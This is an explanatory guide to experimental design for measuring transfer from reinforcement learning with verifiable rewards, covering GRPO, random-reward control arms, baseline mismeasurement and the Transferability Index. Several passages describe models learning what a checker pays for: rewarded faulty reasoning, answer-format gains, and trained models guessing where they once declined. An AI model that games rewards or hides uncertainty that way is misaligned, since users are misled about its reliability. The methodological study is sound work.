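# How to design experiments that show transfer from training with verifiable rewards

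## What a claim of transfer says, and what else could explain the result

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains large language models on problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and programming. The model writes several answers to a problem, the program marks each one right or wrong, and the training procedure makes the right answers more likely. Nobody has to write or grade solutions. The name comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a technical report on a group of openly released models.

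A program can't check most of what language models are used for, so researchers want to know whether the skill that RLVR builds carries over, or transfers, to other kinds of task. Published results differ. Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained a model on mathematics alone and found higher scores on science questions, coding and conversation. *Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared several training domains and ranked mathematics among the least transferable. In the results of *Tulu 3* for a model with 8 billion parameters, RLVR on mathematics and instruction-following raised the score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 84.3 to 87.6, while the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell from 68.7 to 68.2. These studies used different models, data and tests, so their results don't necessarily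 conflict. What such scores imply about transfer depends on the comparison behind them, and knowing what the training does helps identify the right comparison.

### Where RLVR starts

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each position, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws the next token from those probabilities. The model learns these probabilities during pretraining from a huge body of text, most of it from the web. Mid-training continues on a smaller, curated mixture with more task-like material, such as mathematics. The result is a base model. Many developers then add supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains the model to imitate written solutions. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) used 776,000 examples for this stage.

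RLVR can begin after any of these stages. The starting model is the model before the training under study. Huan and colleagues started from a base model, while *Tulu 3* started from one that had already gone through SFT and training on preferences between answers. Models that share a developer and pretraining data form a family, such as Qwen (from Alibaba), Llama (Meta) or OLMo (the Allen Institute for AI). The usual score is pass@1, the share of test problems that a model solves in one attempt. Pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts succeeds.

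### One training step on one problem

*DeepSeekMath* introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common algorithm for RLVR. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) used problems from AIME 2025, an American high-school competition, in its experiments. One problem is to find how many pairs of integers (x, y), both between −100 and 100, satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The left side factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y), so the solutions lie on two lines. One line contains 67 solutions and the other 51. Both contain (0, 0), so the correct answer is 117, and a solver who counts that pair twice gets 118.

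The current model writes a group of eight answers to this problem (*DeepSeekMath* sampled 64 per question). The answers differ because the software draws tokens at random. Suppose two end in 117 and six end in something else. A program compares the final number in each text with 117, and the reward r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Because the program checks nothing else, faulty reasoning that happens to end in 117 gets a 1, and a correct answer gets a 0 if it isn't the final number in the text.

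GRPO then compares each answer with the rest of its group. The advantage of answer i is its reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

With two right answers out of eight, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero, so the rewards give the model nothing to learn from that problem. (The standard deviation is also zero, so *OR Else* (2026) adds a small constant to the denominator.) Dividing by the standard deviation also gives more weight to problems on which the answers vary little in correctness, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. For example, a single right answer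 out of eight would get +2.65, while four right answers would get +1 each.

Last comes the update. Every token of an answer carries that answer's advantage, and the algorithm adjusts the model's weights so that tokens with a positive advantage become more probable and tokens with a negative one less. Clipping limits the change. Let ρ be a token's new probability divided by its old one. The algorithm maximises

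$$\min\big(\rho A,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

With ε = 0.2, a typical value, a token in a right answer brings no further credit once its probability exceeds 1.2 times its old value, and a token in a wrong answer brings no further penalty once its probability falls below 0.8 times its old value. The limit is proportional, so a token with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1 before reaching it, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. A separate term penalises drift from a reference model, usually an earlier version of the same model. The updated model then writes new answers to new problems, and the cycle repeats. The model learns on-policy, from text it has just produced, whereas SFT on a stronger model's solutions is off-policy.

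(The original papers each differ from this picture in one respect. *DeepSeekMath* scored answers with a learned reward model, and *Tulu 3* checked answers by program but trained with PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies. Huan and colleagues combined GRPO with a check of correctness, as much later work does.)

The algorithm can only reinforce what the model already writes at least occasionally. Clay and colleagues rewarded models for producing one exact film quotation. A model that produced it about 3.5% of the time at the start learned to do so reliably, after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that started at about 0.5% never learned to. The arithmetic also works when the rewards have nothing to do with correctness. If a coin toss replaced the program, the group would still have a mean and a standard deviation, some answers would still score above average, and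 the weights would still change.

### Three claims of rising strength

Transfer occurs when training in one domain changes performance on tasks outside it. Checking correctness is what distinguishes RLVR from other training methods, so it is the cause of interest. A claim of transfer from RLVR therefore means that correctness rewards in domain A changed performance in domain B, compared with what the same training would have done without any information about correctness.

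Much of the evidence in the literature supports a weaker claim. Huan and colleagues report that their model scored 42.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a test of hard science questions, before RL on mathematics and 57.7 afterwards. The weakest reading is that the score in B rose, which can be true even if the two measurements used different prompts or different numbers of attempts.

A stronger reading is that RLVR training raised the score. For this to hold, the starting model must score lower when measured under the same conditions, and repeating the training with a different random seed should raise the score again.

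The strongest reading credits the correctness signal. It implies that a twin of the trained model, with the same problems, algorithm and number of steps but with rewards that say nothing about correctness, would have gained less. Write S_B for the score in domain B, and average over training seeds:

$$\text{transfer from A to B} = \mathbb{E}\big[S_B(\text{correct rewards in A})\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[S_B(\text{random rewards in A})\big]$$

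Experimenters can build the twin by making each reward a coin toss, independent of the problem, the answer and everything earlier in the run. Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Probe with Participation Trophies* that this twin meets the definition. Its rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so swapping the answer checker for any other checker would leave the distribution of possible training runs unchanged. The proof requires that no other training decision depends on the answer key, a condition that is easy to break in practice. An experimenter who trains on coin tosses but keeps the checkpoint with the best accuracy violates it, because measuring accuracy requires the answer key.

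Random rewards can make a model worse, and Clay and colleagues found that they do when the training prompts are broad. If the twin got worse in domain B, subtracting its score overstates what the correct rewards added. Reporting the starting model's score next to the scores of both arms (training conditions) lets readers see whether one arm's score rose or the other's fell.

How much of this a study needs depends on how its conclusion will be used. A developer who only wants a better product can stop at the second reading, because it does not matter to users why the training worked. Someone who concludes that practice at getting mathematics right builds general reasoning needs the third. In their controlled study, Huan and colleagues trained one base model separately with RL and with SFT. This comparison distinguishes the effect of RL from that of imitation, but it does not isolate the effect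 of the correctness signal. That gap matters because even random rewards can substantially raise some models' mathematics scores, as *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) showed.

### Rival explanations and their controls

A higher score in domain B has at least nine possible explanations other than transfer. Several of them concern measurement alone.

A study may understate the starting model's score by using a poor prompt or poor settings. In a 2025 essay, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the starting scores in seven popular RL papers with official or standardised evaluations of the same models. They found that most of the papers reported much lower starting scores, and that in quite a few cases the trained model scored below the properly measured starting model.

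Training may also change where the model writes its answers, so that the scoring program finds more of them even though the answers themselves are the same. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) scored the same outputs on 500 multiple-choice science questions with two programs. The measured gain in accuracy from RL was 30.6 points with a program that reads only answers inside a LaTeX box, and 9.8 points with one that also reads answers in running text. Across four pairs of 7-billion-parameter models, 82% of the reported gain on multiple-choice tests outside mathematics came from this change in where answers were written. But Lyu found almost no gain of this kind in one 32-billion-parameter pair with another training recipe.

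Format can explain the result even under the third reading. A checker rewards only answers it can find, so a correctness reward also teaches the model to put answers where the checker can find them. Random rewards don't teach this, so comparing the model with its randomly rewarded twin can't rule out format as the explanation. Ruling it out requires a second scoring of the outputs.

Giving the trained model more attempts per problem than the starting model inflates the measured gain. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes this as a recurring pattern. For example, a model with a 20% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt has an 83% chance of solving it at least once in eight attempts.

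In other rival explanations, the training did change the model, but not for the reason claimed. Any update, even an uninformative one, may amplify habits the model already had. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math models with rewards that had no useful relation to correctness, the share of answers with reasoning written as code rose from 65% to over 90%. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) lists three competing explanations for such gains and treats the question as open. Mere exposure to the training problems, with their topics and wording, may also help in domain B, whatever the training method. The test items may also already be in the pretraining data, in which case RLVR may only improve the model's recall of them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues argued this for Qwen2.5 and the MATH-500 test in *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025).

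The remaining explanations concern how widely the result holds. The effect may be specific to one model family. It may also be luck, which can produce large differences. Mao and colleagues trained one OLMo checkpoint four times with correct rewards, changing only the seed, and the runs ended between 61.5% and 90.5%. Or the researchers may have picked the tasks on which the model improved after seeing the scores. With twenty independent tasks and no real effect on any of them, the chance that at least one passes a 5% significance test is 64%.

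| Rival explanation | Control | Result that points to the rival |
|---|---|---|
| Badly measured starting model | Fair baseline: the starting model with a prompt and settings that suit it | The starting score climbs and most of the gain goes |
| Answer format | One answer-reading program for both models' stored outputs | The gain shrinks on re-scoring |
| Extra sampling | Equal numbers of attempts, with pass@k for both models | The two models draw level at equal k |
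| Amplification of existing habits by any update | Random-reward arm | Random rewards raise the score in B about as much |
| Exposure to the training problems | SFT arm on the same data; the random-reward arm helps too | Another way of training on the same problems gives a similar gain |
| Memorised test items | Benchmarks newer than the model's training cutoff | The gain appears on old tests only |
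| Peculiarity of one family | The same experiment in several model families | Other families show no gain |
| Chance | Several training seeds and enough test items | Replicates differ by as much as the gain |
| Selective choice of tasks | Out-of-domain tasks fixed in advance by preregistration (a dated record of the plan) | The gain disappears over the full list of tasks |

One control cannot replace another. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) trained models to find counterexamples to false theorems, then tested them on standard mathematics benchmarks. It used four training seeds and identical prompts, and kept benchmark examples out of the training data. These controls address chance and several measurement problems. But according to the paper, part of the rise in the MATH-500 score from 0.13 to 0.65 still came from better formatting, because the starting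 model scored so low largely by failing to follow the template from which the scoring program reads answers.

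## Measuring the gain: the starting model, the sampling budget and the transfer score

A gain is one score minus another, so an error in the starting score passes straight into the gain. If a study measures the starting model with an unsuitable prompt or unsuitable settings, the gain it reports has two parts:

$$S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{start}}^{\text{as measured}} = \big(S_{\text{trained}} - S_{\text{start}}^{\text{well measured}}\big) + \big(S_{\text{start}}^{\text{well measured}} - S_{\text{start}}^{\text{as measured}}\big)$$

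The first bracket is the gain from training beyond what better settings alone would have achieved. The second is the score lost to the poor settings, which can be recovered by changing them, without any training.

### Low starting scores in seven papers

Shao and colleagues measured the untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 49.4% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. In their check of seven RL papers, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu set this against a standardised evaluation of the same model, which gave 64.3%. The second bracket is therefore 14.9 points. The table subtracts those points from each gain in the version of the paper that they checked. (In their current abstract, Shao and colleagues give 29.1 points for correct answers instead of 28.8.)

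| What the training rewarded | Reported gain (points) | Gain over 64.3% (points) |
|---|---|---|
| The right format only | 16.4 | 1.5 |
| Nothing in particular (random rewards) | 21.4 | 6.5 |
| Correct answers to a single problem | 24.4 | 9.5 |
| Answers that match an incorrect label | 24.6 | 9.7 |
| Agreement with the model's own majority answer | 26.5 | 11.6 |
| Correct answers | 28.8 | 13.9 |

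Rewarding format alone raised the model's score to 65.8%, about what it scores without training under the standardised evaluation. This is expected if the low starting score came mostly from badly formatted answers. Random rewards produced 74% of the gain from correct rewards on the reported figures, but only 47% on the corrected figures. The gap between those two arms is 7.4 points in both cases, because the starting score cancels when one arm's gain is subtracted from the other's. An incorrect starting score therefore makes claims about the size of a gain, or the ratio of two gains, unreliable, but it doesn't affect the difference between two arms' final scores.

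The correction assumes that the trained models' scores would not change under the better evaluation. In a public exchange about the essay, one reader pointed out that the better evaluation might add 15 points to every model, including the trained ones, which would leave the gains unchanged. The three critics agreed that the ideal check would re-evaluate all the models in one setup, but said that, to their knowledge, the papers' trained weights were not public. Adding 15 points would put the model trained on correct answers at 93.1%. The best score for any 7-billion-parameter model in Huan and colleagues' tables is 90.0%, so an increase that large looks unlikely. A smaller one is quite possible, so the last column of the table is closer to a lower bound than to an estimate.

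The same reader had found an official score of 55.4% for the untrained model, which would have made 49.4% believable. But the 55.4% was for the full MATH test, from which MATH-500 is a selection. On MATH-500, the papers on two other RL methods, Absolute Zero and SimpleRL-Zoo, report 64.8% and 63.6%, and Huan and colleagues report 62.1%. The reader concluded that the seven papers offered too little evidence for confidence in their conclusions. The evidence supports that verdict, which is weaker than saying the conclusions are false.

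*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, by Baobao Algorithm Notes, gives a second-hand summary of the essay's criticisms of the other six papers. One paper reported that training Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single example raised its MATH-500 score from 36.0% to 73.6%. According to the summary, the two scores were measured with different procedures, and the evaluation used an unsuitably low temperature (the setting that controls how strongly sampling favours the most probable tokens). Another paper rewarded a model for confidence and tested it on GSM8K. The untrained model's main problem there was not following the answer format, and it beat the trained model once the critics allowed the usual boxed answers. A third paper, on the INTUITOR method, claimed better transfer from mathematics to code, but its trained model did not exceed the starting model's official few-shot score.

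A few-shot prompt contains several solved examples before the question, while a zero-shot prompt contains none. Chandak and colleagues concede that comparing a trained model's zero-shot score with a starting model's few-shot score isn't fully fair, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a few examples in the prompt, which require no training. This is a reasonable standard for deciding whether to train, but to estimate the effect of training, it would be better to score both models with both kinds of prompt.

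### Templates and prompts

A chat template is the fixed text that marks where the user's message ends and the model's reply begins. Base models have not trained on such text, unlike models that have gone through SFT on conversations. If a study starts from a base model and puts its questions in a chat template, the format is new to the starting model, but the trained model has practiced with it throughout RLVR.

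Wu and colleagues separated this effect from the effect of decoding, the rule for choosing tokens. They measured Qwen and Llama models on MATH-500 in four configurations:

- greedy decoding (always taking the most probable token), without the template
- an average over 16 random samples at temperature 0.7, without the template
- greedy decoding with the template
- an average over 16 random samples with the template

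Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B both scored much lower with the template, and the starting models did best with greedy decoding and no template. RLVR mostly returned Qwen2.5-Math-7B to its best starting score, so most of its apparent gain in mathematics came from adapting to the template.

Using the same template for both models can put the starting model at a disadvantage, even if the study reports the choice. The experimenter should therefore score both models in every configuration and compare each model's best result. To avoid favoring either model in this search, the experimenter should try the same list of prompts on both and choose each model's best prompt using problems outside the test.

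Testing a list of prompts will not reveal the true starting score, though. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that using meaningless placeholder text as the prompt for Qwen2.5-Math-7B raised performance by 19.4% without any training, beating Qwen's default prompt and two other common ones. A well-measured starting score is thus the best score anyone has found so far without training, and another unusual prompt might account for a claimed gain of a few points over it.

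To claim transfer, researchers have to repeat this work in each test domain. A prompt that suits a base model in mathematics may suit it badly in a reading test, and the false part of the gain on that test would then look like transfer.

### Attempts per problem

Three summaries of repeated attempts look alike in print. Avg@k is the average score over k attempts. It has the same expected value as pass@1, and a larger k only makes it steadier. With 30 problems, each of which the model solves half the time, the standard error from random sampling is about 9 points for one attempt per problem and 1.6 points for 32. Pass@k, by contrast, rises with k. If the model solves problem i with probability pᵢ on each independent attempt, then over n problems

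$$\text{pass@}k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[1-(1-p_i)^k\big]$$

Maj@k scores the most common of k answers. A model that answers a question correctly in 40% of attempts has a pass@1 of 40% on that question. If its errors are spread over many different wrong answers, the most common of 64 answers will almost always be right.

The choice of k can change which model scores higher. Suppose the starting model has a 0.3 chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and after training it always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the rest. At k = 1, the trained model scores 60% and the starting model 30%. At k = 8, the trained model still scores 60%, but the starting model scores 94%. Training has made the model more reliable on some problems and worse on others, which a single value of k would hide. Tu and colleagues therefore recommend plotting both models' accuracy against k.

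They also took published scores of RL-trained models and measured the same checkpoints again, with a shared prompt family and answer checker and an average over 32 attempts. Some of the results, in percent:

| Model | Test | Published | Standardised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open-RS3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 46.70 | 30.94 | +15.76 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | Minerva | 47.98 | 39.27 | +8.71 |
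| STILL-3-1.5B | AIME 2024 | 39.33 | 31.46 | +7.87 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AIME 2024 | 72.60 | 66.46 | +6.14 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | AIME 2024 | 50.00 | 51.56 | −1.56 |
| Polaris-7B-Preview | AMC 2023 | 89.00 | 93.59 | −4.59 |
| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning-Qwen-1.5B | AMC 2023 | 79.29 | 85.70 | −6.41 |

Of the 14 published scores in the full comparison, eight were higher than the standardised ones and six were lower, with a median difference of +1.3 points. Published scores are evidently unstable, but apart from Open-RS3 they show little overall bias. The number of attempts can't explain every gap. The published AIME score for Polaris was already an average over 32 attempts, so its 6-point gap must come from something else, such as the prompt, the temperature or the version of the test.

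Tu and colleagues warn that some of the differences combine a change of metric with a change of budget, and they offer the comparison as evidence of how sensitive evaluations are. The comparison also covers only trained models, so it does not show how much they gained over their starting models. If a standardised evaluation lowers the scores of the starting and trained models by 6 points each, the gain stays the same. Measuring how much of a gain remains requires running both models through the same evaluation.

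The sampling budget also includes the limit on output tokens. An answer cut off before its last line scores zero, which penalizes whichever model writes longer answers. Chandak and colleagues therefore include a common output limit among their fixes, along with recommended temperatures and better programs for reading answers.

### Fewer refusals

Suppose a factual test has 1,000 questions. The starting model attempts 600, gets 120 right, and declines the other 400. The trained model attempts all 1,000. It gets the same 120 right and guesses another 40 correctly among the 400 that the starting model declined. The score on the whole test rises from 12% to 16%, but the number of wrong answers also rises, from 480 to 840, and accuracy on attempted questions falls from 20% to 16%. On the 600 questions that both models attempted, accuracy stays at 20%.

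RLVR encourages a model to always answer, because "I don't know" earns the same 0 as a mistake, while a guess sometimes earns 1. If this habit carries over from mathematics to a factual test, the model has transferred a policy about when to answer rather than any skill at finding the answer.

Tu and colleagues found this pattern in factual question answering. At 32 billion parameters, an ordinary Qwen2.5 model left 2,492 questions without an answer that the scoring program could read, while an RL-trained reasoning model left 63. Accuracy on the shared questions was 17.4% for the ordinary model and 17.1% for the RL-trained one. At 14 billion parameters, the number of questions without a readable answer fell from 1,136 to 103, and accuracy on the shared questions fell from 12.5% to 10.0%. Models that had learned to reason by SFT alone left about as few questions without a readable answer (76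 and 102), so the change isn't specific to RL.

The DeepSeek models fit the pattern less well. DeepSeek-V3 left 480 questions unanswered, and DeepSeek-R1 left 81. Shared accuracy also rose, from 27.5% to 34.6%, but more attempts can't explain that gain because it covers only questions both models attempted. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 0.496 to 0.317, whereas it had grown at 14 billion parameters.

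Shared accuracy has a blind spot of its own. The shared questions are largely those that the starting model was willing to try, which are probably the easier ones. A model that had really learned to answer some of the questions it used to decline would show no gain on them. A study should therefore give the accuracy on newly attempted questions as well, next to the number of attempts. (An answer that the program can't read also counts as unattempted here, so some of the supposed refusals may be formatting failures.)

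### The Transferability Index

Huan and colleagues condense a model's transfer from mathematics into one number. They sort tests into three groups: mathematics, other reasoning, and non-reasoning. For each test they divide the gain by the starting score, and they average these relative gains within each group g, which contains the set of tests B_g:

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|}\sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}}$$

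The Transferability Index is the relative gain outside mathematics as a percentage of the relative gain inside it:

$$\mathrm{TI}_{\text{other}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{other}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}, \qquad \mathrm{TI}_{\text{non}} = 100 \times \frac{\Delta R_{\text{non}}}{\Delta R_{\text{math}}}$$

Any transfer score above zero counts as positive transfer. The numbers for a worked example come from an experiment in which Qwen3-14B-Base was trained on mathematics by RL and by two kinds of SFT.

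After RL, the AIME 2024 score rose from 13.0 to 55.7, a relative gain of 328%. AIME 2025 rose by 309%, MATH-500 by 45% and OlympiadBench by 21%, so the four mathematics gains average 176%. In the non-reasoning group, CoQA (questions in a conversation about a passage) rose from 10.0 to 28.2, or 182%. MC-TACO (common sense about time) rose by 9%, IFEval (following instructions) by 1% and HaluEval (recognising made-up content) by 14%. These four gains average 52%, and dividing 52 by 176 gives the published index of 29%.

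CoQA supplies 88% of that average. Without it, the index drops to 4.6%. A starting score of 10% on reading questions is oddly low for a model of this size, so much of the CoQA gain may come from a change in how the model phrases its answers. If a better prompt raised the starting score to 20%, the index would be 9%.

ACPBench, a planning test, has the same effect on the other-reasoning group. The researchers used its multiple-choice questions, on which the base model scored 10.7%. Random guessing among four options would score 25%, so the base model was probably failing to give its answers in a readable form. After RL it scored 65.4%, a relative gain of 511%, and the index for other reasoning is 84%. The index would be 34% if the base score were 25%, and 15% if ACPBench were left out.

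A small gain in mathematics also distorts the index, because the index divides by that gain. The model trained by SFT on solutions that a teacher wrote in non-thinking mode (without a long passage of reasoning before the answer) improved in mathematics by only 18% on average. Its published index for other reasoning is 741.5%, the highest of the three models, although it got worse at coding and at medical questions. Without ACPBench, its index is −24.9%.

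The formula is undefined when the starting score is zero. Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.0 on both AIME tests before RL, yet Huan and colleagues report a non-reasoning index of 76.1% for the trained version, a number you get by leaving out the AIME tests. On the four non-reasoning tests behind that index, the average change was exactly zero points. The CoQA score rose from 0.2 to 0.7, which counts as a relative gain of 250%, and the other three scores changed by −2.3, +2.9 and −1.1 points.

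Some of the printed figures for Qwen3-14B also don't match the scores beside them. The RL model's average for other reasoning is printed as 60.0, even in the current version, but its four scores average 51.0. The non-thinking SFT model's average is printed as 45.2, but its scores average 44.1. The paper also reports other-reasoning indices of 79.6% for RL and 68.6% for SFT on thinking-mode solutions, but the formula gives 83.9% and 85.7%. The recomputed values put this SFT model slightly ahead of the RL model on other reasoning, reversing the published order. Its ACPBench score is also 68.6, which suggests a copying error. The other four indices for these models match the formula to within rounding.

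### Points on each task

The same results in plain percentage points, as changes from the base model, are easier to read:

| Test | Base score | RL | SFT, thinking | SFT, non-thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6 | +15.1 | +13.3 | +6.1 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 29.7 | +10.9 | −7.8 | −6.2 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | +54.7 | +57.9 | +58.6 |
| HeadQA (medicine) | 37.6 | +2.6 | −2.8 | −2.6 |
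| CoQA | 10.0 | +18.2 | −8.3 | −4.7 |
| MC-TACO | 67.7 | +6.3 | −29.5 | −1.6 |
| IFEval | 69.2 | +0.8 | −26.9 | −27.8 |
| HaluEval | 35.7 | +5.0 | −33.4 | −32.4 |

The RL model improved on all eight tests and beat both SFT models on seven. These results support the paper's main contrast better than the index does. They also show that ACPBench scores rose by over 50 points for all three models, so that test can't help distinguish RL from SFT, even though it contributes the most to each model's index.

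Gains in points are less fragile than the index, for two reasons. First, an outlying test affects the average gain in points less than it affects the index. Without CoQA, the RL model's mean non-reasoning gain falls from 7.6 points to 4.0, roughly half, while the index falls to a sixth of its value. Second, points are better for comparing arms because the starting score cancels when one arm's gain is subtracted from the other's. It doesn't cancel in the index, since each arm's relative gains depend on the starting scores and each arm has its own denominator.

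For every test, a transfer study should report the raw scores of the starting model and of each arm, the difference in points with an interval around it, and the number of attempts per problem, along with the prompt, temperature and output limit. If a model can decline to answer, the same row should also give the number of questions attempted and the shared accuracy. If readers need one summary figure, the study can give the mean change in points, with its range when each test is left out in turn. For the RL model that would be +20.8 points on other reasoning, with a range from 9.5 to 26.9. The wide range shows how much the mean depends on ACPBench. Releasing the stored outputs, as Chandak and colleagues ask, lets others re-score them if they doubt the program that reads the answers.

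Raw scores are worth reporting even for researchers who prefer another scale, because the same gain in points means different things at different starting scores. Going from 90% to 95% removes half of a model's errors, while going from 50% to 55% removes a tenth. Readers can calculate both the gain in points and the share of errors removed from the scores before and after training, but they can't recover those scores from a Transferability Index alone.

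## The random-reward arm

The random-reward arm tests whether rewarding correct answers caused a score to rise, which even careful measurement of the score cannot show. It repeats the training run but assigns rewards by coin toss instead of using the answer checker.

### Building the arm

Both arms start from the same weights and use the same problems, optimiser settings and number of updates. In the experiments of Shao and colleagues, one training step with random rewards went like this:

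1. The model writes 16 answers to each of 64 mathematics problems, or 1,024 answers in all.
2. The software gives each answer a reward of 1 with a fixed probability γ, and 0 otherwise. In the main experiments γ was 0.5, a fair coin.
3. GRPO turns the 16 rewards for each problem into advantages, exactly as it would with real rewards.
4. The software splits the 1,024 answers into eight batches of 128 and updates the weights after each batch.

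The correct-reward arm differed only in the second step. If the coin tosses use a separate random number generator, the two arms can train on identical answers until the first update, after which the models and their answers differ. Each run took about 24 hours on eight A100 graphics processors, so the random-reward arm needs as much compute as the run it is meant to check.

The answer key can still leak into the random arm through other parts of the training software. Many pipelines drop problems on which the model's accuracy is too high or too low. If the experimenter filters the problems once, before training, both arms get the same set and the comparison stays valid. A filter that keeps checking accuracy during training would leak information about correctness into the random arm. Some pipelines also skip groups in which every answer earned the same reward, and in the random arm that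 filter must use the random rewards instead of the true ones.

### Why the average update is zero

In a group of two answers, a coin toss decides each answer's reward. If the two tosses match, both advantages are zero and the group doesn't change the model. If they differ, one answer gets an advantage of +1 and the other −1, and each answer is equally likely to get the +1. Averaged over the coin tosses, neither answer becomes more probable.

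The same holds for larger groups. Before the first update on a new set of answers, every token's new and old probabilities are equal, so clipping has no effect. Leaving aside any scaling for length, the update then points in the direction

$$g = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i\, v_i, \qquad v_i = \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{i,t})$$

where vᵢ is the change in the weights that would make answer i more probable. Once the model has written its answers, the vᵢ are fixed and only the advantages are random:

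$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid y_1,\dots,y_G] = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \mathbb{E}[A_i]\, v_i$$

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the advantages in a group always add up to zero. The coin flip doesn't depend on the answer, so every answer in the group has the same expected advantage. That expected advantage must therefore be zero, and so the expected update is zero too. This holds for any γ, whether the model is good or bad at the problems.

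This argument also rules out the explanation that random rewards help a good model because most of the rewarded answers are right. As Shao and colleagues point out, most of the penalised answers are right too. The argument doesn't apply to correct rewards, because the advantage then depends on the answer and can't be averaged separately from vᵢ.

### How the score can move anyway

The proof covers only the first of the eight updates. By the second batch, the first update has already changed the model, and some tokens' probability ratios ρ have moved away from 1. Clipping then matters. If ρ has risen above 1 + ε, a positive advantage no longer pushes the token's probability up, but a negative advantage still pushes it down. Below 1 − ε the reverse is true. Shao and colleagues derive the average result. With μ for the average size of the positive advantages (counting all others as zero), the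 expected push on a token is

$$\begin{cases} +\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho < 1-\varepsilon\\ 0 & \text{if } 1-\varepsilon \le \rho \le 1+\varepsilon\\ -\mu\,\nabla\rho & \text{if } \rho > 1+\varepsilon \end{cases}$$

Clipping pulls a token's probability back when it has moved too far in either direction, but for tokens that are already very likely, the upper limit is out of reach. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.85 would have to exceed 1.02 before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible, so clipping can only pull it up after it falls below 0.68. A token that started at 0.02 is pulled down if it rises above 0.024 and up if it falls below 0.016. The net effect favours whatever the model already tends to write. In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the average probability of the tokens in the model's answers rose when clipping was on and stayed roughly constant when it was off.

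Random drift can also move the score. Updates that average zero across runs are rarely zero in any one run, and hundreds of them add up to a random walk. Suppose a model writes code in 65% of its answers and drift leaves that share unchanged on average. Six runs in ten could still end at 95% and the other four at 20%. If writing code raises the score, the runs that end at 95% would look like successes. Drift alone is therefore a much better explanation for a gain in one run than for a gain that recurs with every seed.

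Picking the best checkpoint then makes drift and measurement noise look like a gain. If 30 checkpoints are equally good and each measured score has independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points, the highest score will be about 4 points too high on average. Shao and colleagues avoided this by reporting the score at the end of training, smoothed over ten steps. The experimenter has to use the same rule for both arms and choose it before looking at the scores.

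### The result on MATH-500

Shao and colleagues report in the 2026 revision of their paper that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 with random rewards and 29.1 points with rewards for correct answers. It started at 49.4%, so the two arms ended at 70.8% and 78.5%. In the random arm, each answer was rewarded with probability γ. Values of γ from 0.001 to 0.7 all led to gains of 15 to 20 points, though at different speeds, and γ = 0 led to no gain. At γ = 0.001, only about one of the 64 problems in each step has any rewarded answer.

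Subtracting one gain from the other leaves 7.7 points for the correctness signal. That number depends on several assumptions.

Subtracting the two scores is informative only if they are precise enough. With 500 questions and the two scores treated as independent, the 95% interval around the 7.7-point difference runs from about 2 to 13 points. Comparing the arms question by question would narrow the interval, while allowing for differences between training runs would widen it. The reported figures have also changed between accounts. A co-author's post on Interconnects, *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, gives gains of 15.8 points for random rewards and 24.6 for correct ones. The difference there is 8.8 points, so it has changed less between accounts than the random-reward gain has.

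The comparison also depends on stopping at 300 steps, because random rewards worked more slowly. At step 150, the model had reached 65.0% with random rewards and 78.2% with correct ones, a 13.2-point gap. By step 300, the correct-reward arm had barely moved and the random arm had closed the gap by more than 5 points. Stopping at step 150 would have nearly doubled the gain attributed to the correctness signal.

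The 7.7 points are the effect of replacing random rewards with correct ones while everything else stays the same, which is all a claim of transfer needs. The subtraction doesn't split the 29.1 points into 21.4 from one process and 7.7 from another, because the correct-reward arm didn't simply go through the same changes as the random arm and then add something. With random rewards, the share of answers containing code climbed to 95.6%, whereas with correct rewards it rose quickly and then fell as the model got better at reasoning in ordinary language.

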